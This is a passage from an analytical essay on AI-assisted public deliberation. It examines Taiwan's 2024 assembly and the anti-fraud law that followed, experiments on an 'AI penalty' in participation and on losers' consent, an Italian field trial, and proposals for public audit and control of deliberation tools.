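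The AI only helped to run the discussions on Stanford's platform. The organisers wrote the policy options, and the members rated them from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. In between, the groups chose questions to put to a panel of experts. In Tang's account, by contrast, members had to persuade their tables to support their ideas before the ideas went to a final vote. The ministry's record includes the ratings but no vote on proposals from the tables.

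The official topic was "information integrity", not fraud. The ministry asked four questions: whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it, and to raise its standards. The background material mentioned forged videos of celebrities, but none of the questions mentioned scams or advertising.

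### What the members supported

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated posts | 88.4% | −4.4 |
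| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Platforms and the government can't both bear primary responsibility, yet at least 71% of members must have agreed with both statements. So the ministry can't use the ratings to answer its first question. Members liked nearly everything on the list, which is common when people rate proposals one at a time instead of choosing between them.

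Support for fines was already about 90% before anyone had discussed them, so the assembly didn't create the demand for tough rules. An ordinary survey of the same people would have found slightly more support, but it is useful to know that support remained high after an afternoon of argument. Discussion most changed support for disclosing algorithms, which fell from about 83% to 56%. Members may have heard good reasons against disclosure, or the experts may have leaned one way. Without a comparison group, the ministry couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

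### The law that followed

The Cabinet approved a set of anti-fraud bills in May 2024 (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*), and the legislature passed the fraud prevention act on 12 July (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). These months match Tang's account. However, in the interview published in February 2026, Tang dates the assembly to "last March", although it met almost two years before the interview was published.

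The bill required large advertising platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, remove scam advertisements, and verify and disclose their advertisers' identities, according to ICRT's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024). By mid-2025, platforms had to remove or restrict a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

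How much of this came from the assembly is uncertain. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) announced that the members' consensus had become Articles 30 to 32 of the draft act. In its longer record of the assembly, the ministry more cautiously described the results as corresponding to the draft. The clearest match is a duty to disclose when an advertisement contains a deepfake (a realistic image or video of a person faked with AI), because members had strongly supported such labels. But checking advertisers' identities was not among the options whose ratings the ministry published.

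The government had also begun to regulate advertising on platforms before the assembly met. In 2023 Taiwan ordered platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products, according to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Tang told legislators sixteen days before the assembly about proposed legal powers over large advertising platforms, then planned as part of a cybersecurity law. In its review of the government's measures against telecom and online fraud, *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, places the new act in a longer series of anti-fraud programmes and legal changes.

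The assembly may well have added political support or changed some of the wording. The government could answer much of the question by publishing its drafts from before 23 March alongside the bill it approved in May.

### Fraud after the law

In the February 2026 interview, Tang said that there were "just no deepfake ads anymore" on Taiwanese social media, but the ministry's figures do not fall to zero. *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that the ministry's scans found 38,139 advertisements impersonating someone in the worst week of 2024, and an average of about 670 a week, or nearly 100 a day, in June 2026. This 98% fall is impressive even allowing for the comparison with a peak week.

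Reuters provides the best outside check because its reporters saw internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's tests, advertiser verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in markets such as Taiwan. This is compatible with the ministry's much larger figure, which reflects the combined effect of several measures over two years, including the ministry's AI scanning and a website for public reports.

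The documents also showed that Meta's system redirected blocked advertisements to users in other countries. Part of Taiwan's gain therefore came from shifting harm to people in those countries, who had no seat in the assembly and could not vote for the legislature.

Police figures cover all reported fraud, not only fraud that began with an advertisement. The November 2024 figures come from the Taipei Times (2024), the November 2025 figures from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, and the latest figures from *假消費異常詐騙暴增275% 刑事局揭露最新手法* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 桃園電子報.

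| Month | Cases | Reported losses (NT$) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 18,204 | 12.6 billion |
| November 2025 | About 13,000 | 6.0 billion |
| October 2026 | 10,627 | 4.0 billion |

Losses have fallen by more than two-thirds since November 2024. However, the police only began publishing this monthly series in August 2024, so it has no baseline from before the act passed. The act also wasn't the only change. In 2025, for example, police and banks stopped about NT$13.7 billion in suspected payments to fraudsters, according to UDN's *劉世芳：境外敵對勢力及跨境詐騙犯罪日增 警政署應主動跨出國內範圍*.

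The police are part of the government too. A private source, the maker of the call-screening app Whoscall, counted 37% fewer scam calls and texts in 2025 than in 2024, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026). This count supports the general trend but doesn't cover advertisements. The authorities clearly don't regard the problem as solved, since police were still pressing Meta in May 2026 to improve its checks on advertisers, according to 劉 (2026), in *科技聯防打詐 165反詐騙專線分階段導入AI*.

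Fraud in Taiwan has fallen a great deal, and the rules for platforms probably helped. These figures don't isolate the effect of the assembly, which would have reduced fraud only through any changes it made to the law.

The ministry set the topic, Stanford's team built the platform, and the Cabinet and legislature acted. At Oxford, Tang defended the process by saying that the minister did not interfere with the briefing material. This protects members from a slanted discussion, but it doesn't let them change the topic. An elected legislature has every right to pass laws, and this law may be a good one. But it would be more accurate to say that a ministry asked people about rules of a kind it was already considering, and most of those people approved.

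### Who stays away when AI is involved

An assembly has no standing unless people are willing to join it. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested whether AI makes people less willing to take part. In February 2025, 1,850 German adults each read six short descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or flagging disruptive behaviour. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, AI tools did the task, and in the other three human moderators did it.

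| Share of responses above the midpoint | Human moderators | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expects good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this gap an "AI penalty". Among 761 people who had shown little or no interest at least once, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. The penalty was larger among people who worried about the risks of AI, and smaller among those who saw benefits in AI or thought an AI could have a personality. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

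The average effect on willingness was small, at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but it could still change who attends. Suppose half of a school's 1,000 parents worry about AI, and 5% of each half would volunteer for an assembly with human facilitators. That gives 25 worried parents and 25 others. If the words "AI facilitator" on the invitation cut the rate among worried parents to 3%, only 15 of the 40 volunteers would be worried about AI. An assembly on the school's AI policy would then be missing many of the parents most likely to object to it, and balancing the volunteers by age and gender wouldn't correct this. The school could ask about attitudes to AI on the sign-up form and balance the group on those.

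None of the descriptions mentioned that a person would check the AI's work or that participants could correct it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would mind a tool they controlled. The respondents also used no AI, and saying they would attend takes much less commitment than spending a Saturday there.

### Ratings from those who came

People who have used such tools often rate them highly. Members of Taiwan's assembly rated the event 8.0 out of 10 on average, and rated the platform 8.5 for giving everyone a chance to take part. They rated the small-group discussions lower, at 7.0.

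These ratings can't establish that people fear AI until they try it. They come from the few who accepted an invitation and stayed all afternoon, so they leave out anyone the technology put off. Taiwan also had no similar event with human moderators for comparison, and such an event might have scored 9. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch make a related criticism of experiments like the one on the Habermas Machine, because their participants had already agreed to take part.

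An organiser could measure both effects in one trial by announcing an AI facilitator in a random half of the invitations and a human one in the rest. The organiser would record who signed up for each and then survey everyone who attended. If the AI groups were happier but contained fewer sceptics, the sceptics' absence would partly explain the higher ratings.

### Accepting a decision one voted against

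Legitimacy matters most to the losing side, since winners rarely need persuading. Political scientists call losers' acceptance of a result "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment that tried to increase this consent by letting people hear from those who disagreed with them. The 181 participants were online workers in the United States.

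1. About half of them spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work.
2. In a second phase, everyone voted on three proposals. One was to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour.
3. About half of each group then explored a map of people who had given interviews. A language model had predicted how much each person supported the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles with differing views, where they could read and hear parts of the interviews.
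4. Everyone learned that the decision had gone against them.

Among people who had not given an interview, the map had large effects on trust in the decision, which rose by 0.71 standard deviations, and on understanding of how it was made, which rose by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though this result is less certain. Support for the policies themselves hardly changed, so people could find a decision more acceptable without agreeing with it any more than before.

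The map raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, by only about 0.18 standard deviations, based on the interaction that Fulay and colleagues report. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so took the loss harder. If so, asking residents for their life stories and then deciding against them carries some risk, even though the interview made people feel more heard.

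The comparison was also weak because people without the map saw only the result and a brief justification. Some called the process impersonal or suspected it was rigged. A plain page with the best arguments from each side might have helped just as much, at far less cost and without model predictions.

### Feeling heard and having influence

The decision in this experiment was simulated. Fulay and colleagues made everyone lose, however they voted, and chose the profiles on each map so that average support matched the announced result. Making everyone lose was reasonable, because people examine a process most closely when it goes against them. But because the outcome was fixed, perceived legitimacy rose among people who had no influence on it. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, though one of them came to trust the display after hearing a recording of their own voice.

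The participant was right that the recordings were genuine. But a council could do the same thing with a decision it had already made. It could interview residents, show them one another's real and moving stories, and then announce that decision. A survey that evening would still show high acceptance.

Surveys of legitimacy therefore need a separate measure of the members' influence. For a written policy, the convener could publish the draft from before the assembly met and mark each change the members caused. Members usually fill in their surveys before anyone has acted on their recommendations, so their ratings can't show what they would think a year later if nothing had happened.

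### A field experiment in Italy

A larger experiment recently finished collecting votes on Le Primarie delle Idee ("the primaries of ideas"), a real political website in Italy where users write policy proposals and then discuss, support and vote on them. Galasso and colleagues (2026) registered the experiment in *Prompting Democracy* and had published no results when they last updated the registration, on 13 October 2026.

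From 25 June to 20 September, the researchers randomly assigned users either to develop proposals in conversation with an AI assistant or to write them using a template. Some assistants followed a fixed sequence of steps and others were more open-ended. Separately, some users saw labels on every proposal showing whether its author had used AI, and others saw no labels. If AI-assisted proposals attract less support with a label than without one, the penalty found in the German survey exists in behaviour too.

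The final vote, from 2 to 6 October, included a test of whether recommendations could steer voters. Users could rank up to three of twelve policy themes. Some received no advice, some were recommended a theme close to their earlier activity on the site, and some were recommended a theme outside it. Users were told the advice came from AI, but the researchers picked the theme at random from the relevant list, so any effect on votes would come from the advice and not from the merits of the theme.

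The experiment has some weaknesses. Users could ignore their assigned way of writing, and the language models that judge the proposals' quality may favour text that another model helped to write. The planned comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted authors needs about 614 people in each group, and the researchers didn't yet know how many had taken part. The main outcomes are also measured only up to the vote, so they will show whether AI helps a proposal win support on the site, but not whether any party or government adopts it.

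### Public control of the tools

Ohren and colleagues propose a "democracy-in-the-loop", in which a group of citizens shares control of the tool itself, taking the role that a single operator has in a human-in-the-loop system. They argue that a single operator has to stand in for a whole society and usually can't challenge the system's basic assumptions. The citizens would question the tool's sources and values and have it adjusted as they went along. Mariani and colleagues used the same phrase more loosely for ORBIS.

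The proposal depends on "meaningful frictions", deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think. Ohren and colleagues tried these in 2024 with about 70 people in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. Participants discussed jobs and AI with the help of a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on 30 disclosed sources. They had to agree on a single question before anyone could type it in. They could also see how a quiz had sorted them into types such as "technology skeptic" and that their type affected the chatbot's answers.

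Arguing about the wording led several groups to discuss the underlying problem instead of jumping to solutions. Many participants disliked the types and thought they reinforced divisions. In Kraków people distrusted government sources, while in Madrid they were wary of the news media. Such reactions are desirable when people inspect a tool. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of field notes and interviews with facilitators, and no groups used an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The organisers also chose the topic, participants could not redesign the software, and no authority was waiting for the result.

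Friction adds time by design. The Turku students received about €40 an hour, so an extra hour for inspecting the AI would have cost nearly €19,000 for all 470, not counting facilitators' pay.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, proposes control through public institutions instead. A few AI laboratories and civic technology firms now own most of the infrastructure, which Weinberg compares to privatising the machinery of elections. The proposed remedies include international certification, audits before a government renews a contract, laws on who may store and reuse what citizens say, and public money for open-source platforms. Participants would also check and correct AI summaries before decision-makers received them, as they did in Esch.

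The most demanding proposal is to test whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and to bar any tool that fails from public use. In the street-closure consultation, a tester could plant comments like the three about the steps and count how many appeared in the report. A team of people would have to summarise the same comments for comparison. This would be too expensive for one town, but reasonable for a national body that tested each product once for everybody and again after each major update.

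Weinberg gives no total cost but considers the sums modest compared with what governments spend on developing AI. Money may not be the main obstacle. Audits need specialists who are hard to attract on public salaries, and open code helps only if somebody reads it, as the long-lasting bug in Polis showed.

Even a certified and audited tool can be used in a consultation whose result a minister has already decided. Weinberg proposes that organisers and independent auditors trace recommendations through to later laws and publish what happened to them. Officials could still ignore an assembly, but doing so would be embarrassing. A promise made in advance is stronger, but it requires officials to give up some freedom before they know what they will be asked to do.

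The school assembly from the opening example has such a promise from its head and can widen the question it received, but it doesn't control the model that groups the 400 comments. On the first evening, the members could ask to read the model's instructions and vote on whether to use it. This might take ten minutes, provided the school's contract lets them see the instructions.
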